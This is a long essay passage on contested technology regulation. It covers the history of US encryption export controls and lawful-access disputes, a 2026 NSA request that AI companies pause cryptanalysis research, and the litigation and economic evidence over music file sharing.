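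Until the 1970s, cryptography was mostly the work of governments. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, tried to restrict publications by university researchers who took up the subject. It had no legal authority to do so, and by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA had more success when it asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review. They agreed, and by 1982 they had submitted 25 papers without mishap.

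Products were easier to control than papers, because American law treated encryption as a munition and companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s the government readily approved exports of mass-market software only if its keys were about 40 bits or shorter. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in about eight days. Meanwhile, foreign companies could build their own versions of published American algorithms.

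In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence for about three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book.

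In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, proposing Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls with an algorithm the NSA had designed in secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Critics objected that the stored keys would attract thieves and that nobody outside government could check the algorithm. Landau writes that American industry did not support the plan, but Foley describes industry leaders who agreed to make or sell compatible products because the government could safely ease export rules for those products.

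In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while shutting out the police. Each chip transmitted a block of data that investigators would need to recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. But the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 2^16, or 65,536, attempts. Blaze could find a false block in roughly 40 minutes, which was slow for a phone call but practical for email. The flaw meant that criminals could use the chip to hide their messages from investigators, though it did not expose anyone's messages.

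Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the question. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), its committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although some investigations would suffer. It recommended that no law should bar Americans from using any form of encryption, and that the government should relax export controls gradually without abolishing them. Most of the members had seen classified material, and they thought the public could debate the policy without it. The committee weighed the question carefully, but it had no measurement of how much crime encryption would conceal.

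President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, though exporters still needed licences for many products. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had sued in 1995 over the rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

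The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules. The new rules, announced in September 1999 and in effect from January 2000, let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single review. They also let programmers put free source code online after notifying the authorities.

### Counting foreign products

Opponents of export controls had argued that foreign buyers would get encryption elsewhere, and researchers looked for the products available to them. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the survey in 2016, in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, and found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from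 outside the United States.

The two teams gathered their lists differently, so the difference between 805 and 546 does not show that the foreign industry shrank. Both counts establish that an American law could not keep encryption from a foreign customer who made some effort to find it, and someone planning a serious crime would need only one good product.

But a list of products does not show how many people use them. A hundred obscure programs may have fewer users between them than one messaging app that comes with the phone. In terms of the earlier accounting of leakage, the list shows where use could move but not how much would. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a national restriction could not stop every determined person, but weak evidence about its effect on everyone else.

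### Why the American government gave up

The courts mattered less than their prominence in this history suggests. When the White House announced the new rules, the government had lost before an appeals court panel but could still have won on rehearing or in the Supreme Court. A later appeals decision, in 2000, held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open how much the government could regulate it. The litigation made the controls harder to defend and probably encouraged the government to end the dispute by changing the rules.

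Congress felt more direct pressure from business. American companies were losing foreign sales, and online shops and banks needed encryption that a student could not break. The spread of encryption abroad made the companies' complaint more persuasive, because a restriction that mostly moved sales to foreign competitors was hard to justify.

The NSA also had another way to read messages. According to Landau, it had noticed by the late 1990s that even countries without much technical sophistication were using strong cryptography. It agreed not to oppose looser export rules, and in return received support for breaking into foreign computers. It had less need to break encryption if it could read messages on the computers where they were typed.

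The dispute therefore ended mainly through infeasibility and commercial accommodation, two of the four endings described earlier. Landau thinks the restrictions slowed the use of strong encryption both abroad and in the United States. They failed to contain the mathematics but delayed its appearance in ordinary products, and this delay was very useful to an agency that listens to ordinary communications. The FBI, which had no comparable ability to break into computers, was unhappy with the settlement.

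### The case for police access and the case against it

The FBI's complaint became much more prominent in 2014, when Apple changed the iPhone's software so that reading most of the data on a phone required the user's passcode. In a speech that October, the FBI's director, James Comey, argued that court orders were becoming less effective in practice. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build in the means to carry out wiretaps, but it did not cover many newer services. Comey said that call records and whatever a suspect had backed up online could not replace the contents of a phone. He wanted companies to plan for lawful access when they designed their products, and he denied asking for a secret back door.

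This is a serious argument, and the British government makes much the same one. A judge can authorise the police to search a home or open a parcel, and it isn't obvious why a company should be able to create a place the police can't search even with a warrant.

The best-known reply came from fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Landau, in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that any system for giving the police access would make everybody less secure. Many systems now use a fresh key for each conversation and then destroy it, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. But a provider that must be able to recover old messages has to keep something that unlocks them. Access systems are also complicated, which leads to more flaws, and whoever holds the keys becomes an obvious target.

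Another question was whose police should have access. If someone buys a phone in one country and uses it in a second to call a third, at least three governments could demand the contents of the call. A company that builds a way in for a democracy will also find it harder to tell an authoritarian government that none exists.

Intruders have already exploited built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's equipment to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024, according to press reports, Chinese hackers got into systems that American telephone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. These breaches show that the harm from access goes beyond some lost privacy for criminals. They do not prove that every form of access would do more harm than good. Telephone networks have had wiretapping functions for decades,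 and no government has removed them because of these breaches.

The Obama administration considered legislation in 2015 and decided against it, partly because wider use of encryption would protect Americans from attack. Two former directors of the NSA had also supported strong encryption. Landau therefore calls the dispute "security versus security".

In 2016, a court almost ruled on whether the government could force Apple to help unlock an iPhone. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and left behind a locked work iPhone. The FBI obtained an order that Apple write software to disable the phone's protections, including one that could erase the data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the law did not require it to comply and that the software would endanger other phones. Before the court could rule on Apple's objections, the FBI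 paid outsiders who had found another way in. The phone contained no useful evidence, but both sides had cared about more than this phone because a ruling against Apple could have applied to many others.

### Why a few companies are a chokepoint

PGP had offered strong encryption for free since 1991, but it was awkward to use and most people never tried it. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default for all its users in 2016, when they were already making more than 100 million voice calls a day. They began using strong encryption without needing any interest in cryptography.

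Most people's encryption therefore depends on decisions by a few companies with staff, property and customers in countries whose governments can fine them or order them to change a product. In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested one such change, in which a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation. This would leave the encryption intact, but the company would have to deceive its users about who was listening.

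Britain's dispute with Apple shows the power and limits of a chokepoint. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot open the data even when served with a warrant. In early 2025 the press reported that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February.

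Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued another order in September. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), Apple's original claim ended after a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

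On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after officials had refused to comment for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the argument that merely admitting this would damage national security. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. The contents of the notice remain secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November.

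A single order to one company was apparently enough to remove a form of protection from a whole country. A determined British criminal can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it. The GCHQ officials argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about an access scheme, which is plausible for careless criminals. But the police most want to reach the careful ones, and the order also affects customers nobody suspects of anything.

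The European Union has been moving away from scanning encrypted messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. With end-to-end encryption, software on the user's phone would have to check the messages before encrypting them. This is technically possible, and Apple designed a system for checking photographs on the phone in 2021, but abandoned it after protests.

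By 1 December 2026 negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the proposal, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In July, Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had also moved to exclude such chats from a temporary scheme that lets companies scan other messages voluntarily. The EU has extended the scheme until 2028.

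The permanent law is still under negotiation. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats. The next round was due on 8 December. Negotiators disagree about whether a judge should have to approve scanning and whether companies may look for new images and for adults grooming children. Known images are easier to detect because software can compare them with a list. Recognising new material involves guesswork, and rare errors add up. If a service carried 10 billion messages a day and its software wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

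### How much encryption has hurt the police

American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps. In 2014, the year of Comey's speech, investigators encountered encryption in 25 of 3,554 authorised wiretaps and could not read the messages in four. In 2019 they encountered it in 464 of 3,225 and could not read the messages in 438. The share of wiretaps with unreadable messages rose from about 0.1% to about 14%. In 2014 the figures supported the claim that the problem was negligible, but by 2019 they no longer did.

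Even the later numbers may understate the difficulty, because detectives have little reason to apply for a wiretap on a service they know is encrypted. The numbers may also overstate the damage, since a wiretap that encounters encryption can still reveal whom the suspect contacts, or capture other calls that investigators can understand. The reports do not show how many prosecutions failed because investigators lacked the encrypted messages.

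A more basic problem was that the FBI had overcounted the locked phones. It said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, despite having legal authority to search them. In May 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once because it had combined several databases. The Washington Post reported an internal estimate of about 1,200, less than a sixth of the figure the FBI had used to argue for new legislation.

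Even a correct count would include phones like the one from San Bernardino, which had nothing useful on it. It would also not show what investigators found elsewhere. Phones create new evidence as well as locking some away. Landau mentions a suspect whose phone showed that its flashlight app was on for an hour at the time police believed the suspect was burying a body in the woods.

Police can also attack the service or the device. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators read millions of messages from EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones popular with organised criminals. By 2023 Europol had attributed more than 6,500 arrests to the operation. Police can therefore still catch some criminals who use encryption, but success on this scale is unusual, and small police forces cannot carry out such an operation for every locked phone.

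The wiretap reports and the count of phones cannot measure how many crimes police would have solved with access, or how many thefts and intrusions encryption has prevented. Both numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody has observed. To estimate how well an access rule works, researchers would have to compare similar investigations with and without it, and find out how many suspects changed services. The removal of Apple's feature in Britain might make a rough comparison possible, if the government published the necessary figures.

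### The 2026 request to stop looking for weaknesses

The latest dispute is about research into breaking encryption. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

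On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory, in which the agency warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. New encryption cannot protect copies already taken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used public-key methods.

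The NSA had also asked the companies to pause their research. According to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done so, though VandeHei considers it unclear whether every company complied. The NSA is also weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. These would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s.

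In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027.

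The NSA's request is easier to defend as a delay than as a permanent ban. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research, and China cannot steal a method that no one has worked out yet. A delay of a few months could be valuable if banks, hospitals and governments used it to replace vulnerable systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make decisions about such work.

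The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous weakness, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, other countries may find the same weaknesses, and defenders will know less about what needs replacing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no commercial interest in the subject would make the same argument.

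The case for the pause depends largely on whether rivals are more likely to steal a discovery or to make it themselves. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Those estimates concern AI in general and may not hold for code-breaking. If they are roughly right, though, a pause that binds only American companies could use up most of their lead before even OpenAI and Anthropic have finished replacing their own encryption.

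## File sharing: enforcement, legal services and a disputed loss

Record companies had an easier case against file sharing than the NSA had against public use of strong encryption, because most of the copying was illegal from the start. Between 1999 and 2026 they sued the companies that made copying easy, thousands of people who shared music, and an internet provider that kept such people connected. The lawsuits did not stop the copying, but the record business eventually recovered by selling music differently. Economists still disagree about how much the copying cost it.

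### Why Napster was easy to shut down

Napster, which appeared in 1999, left songs on users' own computers and kept only an index of who had what on its servers. A user searched the index for a song, then downloaded it directly from another user's computer. Earlier music sites had kept songs on large central machines, often at universities. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, explains that those sites were easy to close because copyright owners only had to threaten whoever ran the machines.

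Napster did away with the central store of music, but users still needed its central index to find one another, so a court could stop the whole service by giving orders to one company. When Napster had to block searches for certain artists, and later to keep all copyrighted music out of the index, users began to leave. They took their songs with them, which gave the remaining users less reason to stay.

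Gnutella, the next popular system, has no central index. A user's program needs the address of only one or a few other participants. It sends them a search, they pass it on to their own connections, and any computer with the song can reply. Nobody owns Gnutella, and anyone can write a program that works with it. A court that shuts down one participant removes little more than that person's songs.

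In practice, though, Gnutella was less decentralised than it was designed to be. Most users took songs without offering any, so a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files. The people supplying them were not anonymous, because anyone downloading a song, including a record company's lawyer, could find the internet address it came from. The record companies could no longer stop file sharing at a single central point, but they could look for the people who shared the most.

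### The law from Napster to Cox

In February 2001 a federal appeals court largely upheld an order against Napster. The company had relied on the 1984 ruling that protected the makers of video recorders. Unlike a manufacturer, who cannot see what customers do with a machine after selling it, Napster knew that infringing songs were on its index and could have removed them. It closed the service that July.

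Napster's users had plenty of alternatives. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) report in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* that the network behind the program KaZaA had 3.5 million people online at once by the end of 2002. By 2006 the major networks together had about 10 million. Much of Napster's activity had leaked, in the sense used earlier, to other suppliers.

Two companies that distributed decentralised programs, Grokster and StreamCast, had more success in the lower courts. They argued that they resembled the makers of video recorders, since their software had lawful uses and they could not control what people did with it. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in 2005, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement. Both companies had courted former Napster users, which was good evidence of that aim. The Court did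 not ban the technology. A programmer who released similar software without promoting piracy faced much less legal risk, and copies already on people's computers still worked.

From 2003 until it gave up the campaign in 2008, the industry also sued roughly 35,000 people who shared music. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas of Minnesota to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, or $9,250 a song. Suing sharers rather than downloaders made sense when a few people supplied most of the files, but the lawsuits were expensive and made the industry unpopular with its customers.

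The most recent big target was the internet provider Cox Communications, which more than 50 record labels sued in 2018. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that the labels accused Cox of ignoring over 163,000 notices about subscribers who were downloading songs illegally. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019. In 2024, an appeals court overturned part of the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox said the new trial could have cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

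On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that a copyright owner must show that the provider intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it, and that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but argued for keeping other grounds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

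Cox could have disconnected the subscribers, so the case was not decided on whether enforcement was possible. American internet providers can still restrict file sharing, but unless Congress changes the law, copyright owners now have much less power to make them do so.

### The prediction that sellers would have to compete with free copies

Biddle and colleagues used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share digital files, from Gnutella to friends swapping discs. They started from three assumptions: that some users will be able to copy anything sold to a mass market, that users will copy things if it is possible and interesting to do so, and that fast connections link users. It follows that once one user breaks the lock on a song or film, copies can spread to the others.

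A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose a million people buy a film, and each has only a one in 100,000 chance of managing to remove the lock. The chance that nobody manages it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. The studios had a real example in the lock on DVDs. Once somebody had broken it, the code for doing so spread through websites, discussion groups and T-shirts, even though American law banned such tools.

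However, a single unlocked copy does little damage if it can't spread. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that even a weak lock would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because somebody in every group would have to break it. Once everyone could search everyone else's files, even a sophisticated lock would be useless. The researchers weren't sure whether worldwide search would survive the lawsuits. If it didn't, they expected people to share with friends over the internet, where prosecutors would have trouble seeing them. Popular songs would still spread quickly, because most people belong to several social groups.

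They concluded from this that a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without locks. A pirated song file plays on anything, while a locked one from a shop does not, so a shop that adds stronger locks is charging for a worse product. Sellers, they argued, would have to compete on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security".

Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, charging 99 cents a song, and had sold 50 million songs by March 2004. The songs came with copy protection at first, so a mild restriction evidently did not deter every buyer. By 2009 the major labels had agreed to let Apple sell their songs without it.

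The subscription services that followed were even more convenient. In Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's data from 2002, a typical pirated song took about 20 minutes to find and download, and 63% of download requests failed or were cancelled. A streaming service plays almost any song immediately, for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. It also keeps its songs locked, and a subscriber who stops paying loses access to them. Biddle and colleagues were therefore right about convenience and price but too pessimistic about locks, which people accept if they hardly ever notice them.

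Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to Danaher, Smith and colleagues in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*. IFPI, the industry's trade body, reported revenue of $29.6 billion for 2024, more than two thirds of it from streaming. But adjusted for American inflation, the 2000 figure is worth nearly $50 billion in 2024 dollars, so revenue remains well below its old peak, even if the two sources count revenue slightly differently.

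The industry recovered while piracy continued. *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2016) calculates from Cisco's traffic figures that the volume of material people obtained through file sharing grew by more than 40% between 2008 and 2014. Much of that may have been video, which takes up far more space than music, but the growth still suggests that the industry found paying customers without first stopping piracy.

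### How many sales did file sharing displace?

American shipments of compact discs fell by 25% between 2000 and 2005, to 705 million, and the timing made file sharing an obvious suspect. A download can replace a purchase, but it can also introduce someone to a band whose albums they then buy, or go to someone who would never have paid.

A simple comparison cannot separate these effects, because popular albums attract both buyers and pirates. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tried to solve the problem with a natural experiment. They obtained records of 1.75 million file transfers from two servers over 17 weeks in late 2002, and matched the American music downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums. Stripped of some detail, their model was

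S = γD + a + q + u

where S is an album's sales in a given week and D its downloads. The album's usual level of sales is a, the trend over time is q, and u is everything else. The number they wanted was γ, the change in sales that one more download causes. The difficulty is that u includes sudden changes in popularity, which raise downloads too.

They therefore looked for something that changed downloads without affecting American demand for music, and chose German school holidays. German users supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded. During the holidays, more German teenagers would be at home and online, so Americans should have found songs more easily. If downloads displaced purchases, American sales should have dipped during those holidays.

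Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found that the effect of downloads on album sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even their least precise results ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of the fall in sales in 2002.

The economist Stan Liebowitz has spent years criticizing this result. The most damaging criticism concerns the holiday data. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf reported that an average of 9.855 million of Germany's 12.491 million pupils, or 79%, were on holiday in any week. In *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper* (2017), Liebowitz says this is about four times the number the German school calendar implies. He also found that the holiday data were a week out of step with the download data.

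The supposed effect of the holidays was also remarkably large. Moving from no German pupils on holiday to all of them added 8.3 downloads per album a week, although the average album had only 4.4. On a straight-line estimate, sending the 9.855 million pupils back to school would remove about 6.5 downloads, more than the average album had. Liebowitz similarly argued in *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test* that American file sharing would have to stop whenever all German pupils were in class. In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016), Liebowitz separately calculated that the extra files from a school holiday were less than 0.2% of those available to Americans.

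Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that a few heavily downloaded albums drove the estimate, and that 8.3 was less than the weekly average for albums downloaded at least once. They argued that Liebowitz had left out many German pupils who shared music, including those over 17 and under 12. They also got similar results from variations on the method, such as combining the holidays with the dates of bands' German tours. But according to Liebowitz, they never explained the 79%. The tour measure also uses the number of pupils on holiday, so a mistake in that number would affect it too. Since they have not released their download data, nobody else can check how much the errors matter. Their finding is weak evidence that file sharing did no harm, though the errors do not show that file sharing was harmful.

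Other economists asked people what they had bought and downloaded. In *Piracy on the High C's*, Rob and Waldfogel (2004) surveyed 412 students at four American universities. They estimated that each album downloaded reduced purchases by about a fifth of an album, and possibly much more, and that downloading had cut the students' recent purchases by about 10%. Rob and Waldfogel acknowledge that college students in 2003 were hardly typical consumers, so the survey cannot be used to estimate a national total.

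Zentner (2006), in *Measuring the Effect of File Sharing on Music Purchases*, used a survey of 15,000 Europeans in which people who regularly downloaded music were more likely to buy it, presumably because they liked music more. To correct for this, Zentner compared people by internet skills and connection speed, which make downloading easier. Downloading then appeared to reduce the probability of buying music by 30%, and Zentner roughly estimated that sales in 2002 would have been 7.8% higher without it. The method works only if skilled users with fast connections don't differ in their appetite for music for some other reason, such as having more games and websites to use instead.

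In a later survey of the research, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf describe a displacement of about 20% as a typical estimate, and conclude that other changes must have caused much of the decline in recording sales. But Liebowitz (2016) concludes in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales* that the estimates from most studies imply that file sharing could account for the entire fall up to about 2005.

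The two positions are easier to understand once the displacement rate is separated from the total loss, which also depends on the number of downloads:

lost sales = displacement rate × albums downloaded

The same displacement rate can support either side of the dispute, depending on how many downloaded songs count as an album. American households were swapping more than 300 million files a month around 2005, or 3.6 billion a year. Suppose all of these were songs. At 12 songs to an album, they make 300 million albums, and a displacement rate of 0.2 gives 60 million lost sales, about a quarter of the fall of 235 million discs since 2000. But many people used to buy a whole album for a few songs. If three downloaded songs satisfy them as well as the album would have, the same files amount to 1.2 billion albums and 240 million lost sales, about the whole fall.

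The fall in sales had other possible causes. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf note that real revenue had risen by about 75% during the 1990s, partly because people were replacing vinyl records and cassettes with compact discs, which could not go on forever. Sales had also slumped around 1980, long before the internet could have affected them. They add that households without a computer cut their spending on discs by 43% between 1999 and 2004. This last figure is less persuasive than it seems, because many better-off households bought computers in those years, and the ones left without were probably poorer.

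### Lost sales and lost music

Lost sales matter to record companies, but for everyone else it matters more whether file sharing reduces the amount of good music being made. American copyright exists to encourage people to create, and Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2009) argue in *File-Sharing and Copyright* that displaced sales alone do not show that this encouragement has failed.

Rob and Waldfogel's survey shows how different the two questions are. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania how much each album was worth to them, and assumed that the students would have bought any album they valued at more than $15. Downloading reduced spending on hit albums by about $25 per student but made each student $70 better off. About $25 of that gain was money the record companies would otherwise have received. The other $45 was the value of albums the students would never have bought,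 and it came at nobody's expense because an extra copy of a song is practically free.

This calculation assumes that the supply of music is fixed. If lower revenue led musicians to record less, or record companies to stop paying for promising newcomers, listeners would eventually lose what they had gained. A survey of students' record collections cannot measure that loss, because it covers only albums that were made.

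Waldfogel took up this question in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), measuring the quality of each year's music in three ways. One used critics' retrospective lists of the best albums. The other two used sales and radio airplay to see how well each year's music held up as it aged, since people stop playing poor songs sooner. Waldfogel found no sign that quality had fallen since Napster, and the sales and airplay measures suggested that it had risen.

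Cheaper production is a plausible explanation for Waldfogel's result. The technology that made copying almost free also reduced the cost of recording, promoting and distributing an album, so small labels could release music for audiences that would once have been too small. The result therefore does not show that file sharing was harmless to creation, because without piracy the cheaper technology might have led to even more good music. A measure of overall quality may also miss some losses, since Danaher and colleagues report that investment in local music declined in some countries while revenue was falling. But the shortage of new music that some people predicted did not occur.

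### What warnings and blocks achieved

France tried to deter individual file sharers without suing thousands of them. Under its 2009 Hadopi law, people caught sharing files received a warning the first two times and risked legal action only after the third.

Danaher and colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with sales in other European countries, using data from the four major labels. As public awareness of the law grew, French sales rose 22 to 25% above the level expected from sales in the other countries. The increase was larger for heavily pirated genres, as one would expect if the law caused it.

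The comparison assumes that, without the law, French sales would have followed the same path as sales elsewhere. The file-sharing news site TorrentFreak objected that French sales had risen more steeply before the law than after it. That would undermine the result only if French sales were already growing faster than those in the other countries. A survey of French internet users provided stronger evidence against the result. Its abstract, in La Quadrature du Net's *Studies on file sharing*, reports that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, and that people who knew more about it moved to channels the authorities weren't monitoring.

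Both findings could be partly right. A modest number of new customers was enough to increase iTunes sales by a quarter, so the law could have helped Apple and the labels even if most pirates carried on. Danaher, Smith and Telang later complained that people were reading too much into their study. They had tested only whether the law raised iTunes sales, not whether it was good policy. IFPI had paid Danaher to present the results to it, as the 2012 version of the paper discloses.

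Britain chose to block websites. In 2012 the courts ordered six internet providers, which together held almost the entire market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more video sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks did not remove any pirated films from the internet, and users could get round them with a virtual private network or a copy of the site at a new address.

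Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records of individuals' browsing. Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites, since a block matters more to a daily user than to someone who never visited. If blocking worked, the heaviest users should have changed their habits most.

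After the block on The Pirate Bay, its users visited other piracy sites and virtual private network services more often, but did not increase their use of legal services. After the blocks of 2013 and 2014, total piracy fell among the affected users. In 2014 their use of paid streaming sites rose by 7 to 12%, and new subscriptions increased.

In the leakage accounting, the first block mostly moved activity to other suppliers or into circumvention, whereas the later ones stopped some of it. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard it is to find a replacement. Somebody who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing all the familiar ones they have to search for a new site, learn how to use it and hope it won't infect their computer, so a legal subscription starts to look attractive. The researchers acknowledge that a larger number of blocks may also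 make enforcement look more serious.

Research on closing sites fits this explanation reasonably well. When the American authorities shut down Megaupload in 2012, a vast collection of stored files disappeared, and legal sales of blockbuster films increased. The closure of the German site Kino.to removed only a convenient set of links, which new sites soon supplied again, and legal viewing did not increase.

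The British results are the best evidence in this dispute that a leaky restriction can achieve something. But they measure the use of legal sites among affected users, and that rose by only about a tenth. The Motion Picture Association of America gave unrestricted funding to the research programme behind the work. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed this in an earlier version of their paper and say the association had no editorial control.

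The evidence on lawsuits against individuals is mixed. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues cite research in which the threat of being sued discouraged people from sharing music. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accept that the number of file sharers fell after the record industry announced its first suits in 2003, but say that record sales barely responded. Perhaps the people who stopped sharing would not have bought much music anyway.

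### Why the dispute faded

Better legal music services did more than anything else to end the argument over file sharing. When the industry began to grow again, researchers still disagreed about how much money it had lost, and the courts had not stopped the copying. But by then most listeners could get nearly all the music they wanted for a monthly fee, and record companies earned more from licensing those services than they could have expected to recover by suing teenagers for file sharing.

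The law still played a large part in this. Apple and Spotify needed the labels' permission, and a company that offered the same catalogue without paying for it would have been shut down by the courts, as Napster was. Licensed services therefore had to compete with pirate sites that were awkward and sometimes dangerous, but never with an equally polished free service run by a large company. Although copyright law could not contain copying, it was fairly effective against unlicensed businesses, which made it easier to charge a modest price. Kerr's account, in which lawsuits prepared the way for iTunes, is plausible for the same reason, although nobody can observe how quickly a good legal service would have succeeded without them.

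The accommodation is also incomplete. The labels pursued Cox for nearly eight years, mostly while streaming was making them richer, and film companies benefited most from the British blocks. Enforcement continued because another billion dollars is worth pursuing even for a company that doesn't think piracy is destroying it.

The dispute over the size of the harm ended when the journal that had published Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's defence of their study rejected Liebowitz's reply. The editor did not say which side was right but, according to Liebowitz, wrote that continuing to debate this one paper would not help researchers or readers.

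## Pornography: a settled question that reopened

Better music services ended most of the argument over file sharing, but no business arrangement could satisfy most opponents of pornography. American courts and prosecutors nevertheless stopped interfering with most of what adults watched, and by the early 2000s few people expected that to change. Since 2023, the United Kingdom and more than half of the American states have introduced restrictions to keep children from viewing pornography.

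### Two commissions and the law before the web

In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to study whether pornography led to crime. It reported in 1970 that it had found no reliable evidence of this, and recommended letting adults buy what they liked while keeping limits on sales to children. President Nixon and the Senate rejected the report. In 1986 another commission, appointed by Attorney General Edwin Meese, concluded that sexually violent material did cause sexual violence, and called for more prosecutions.

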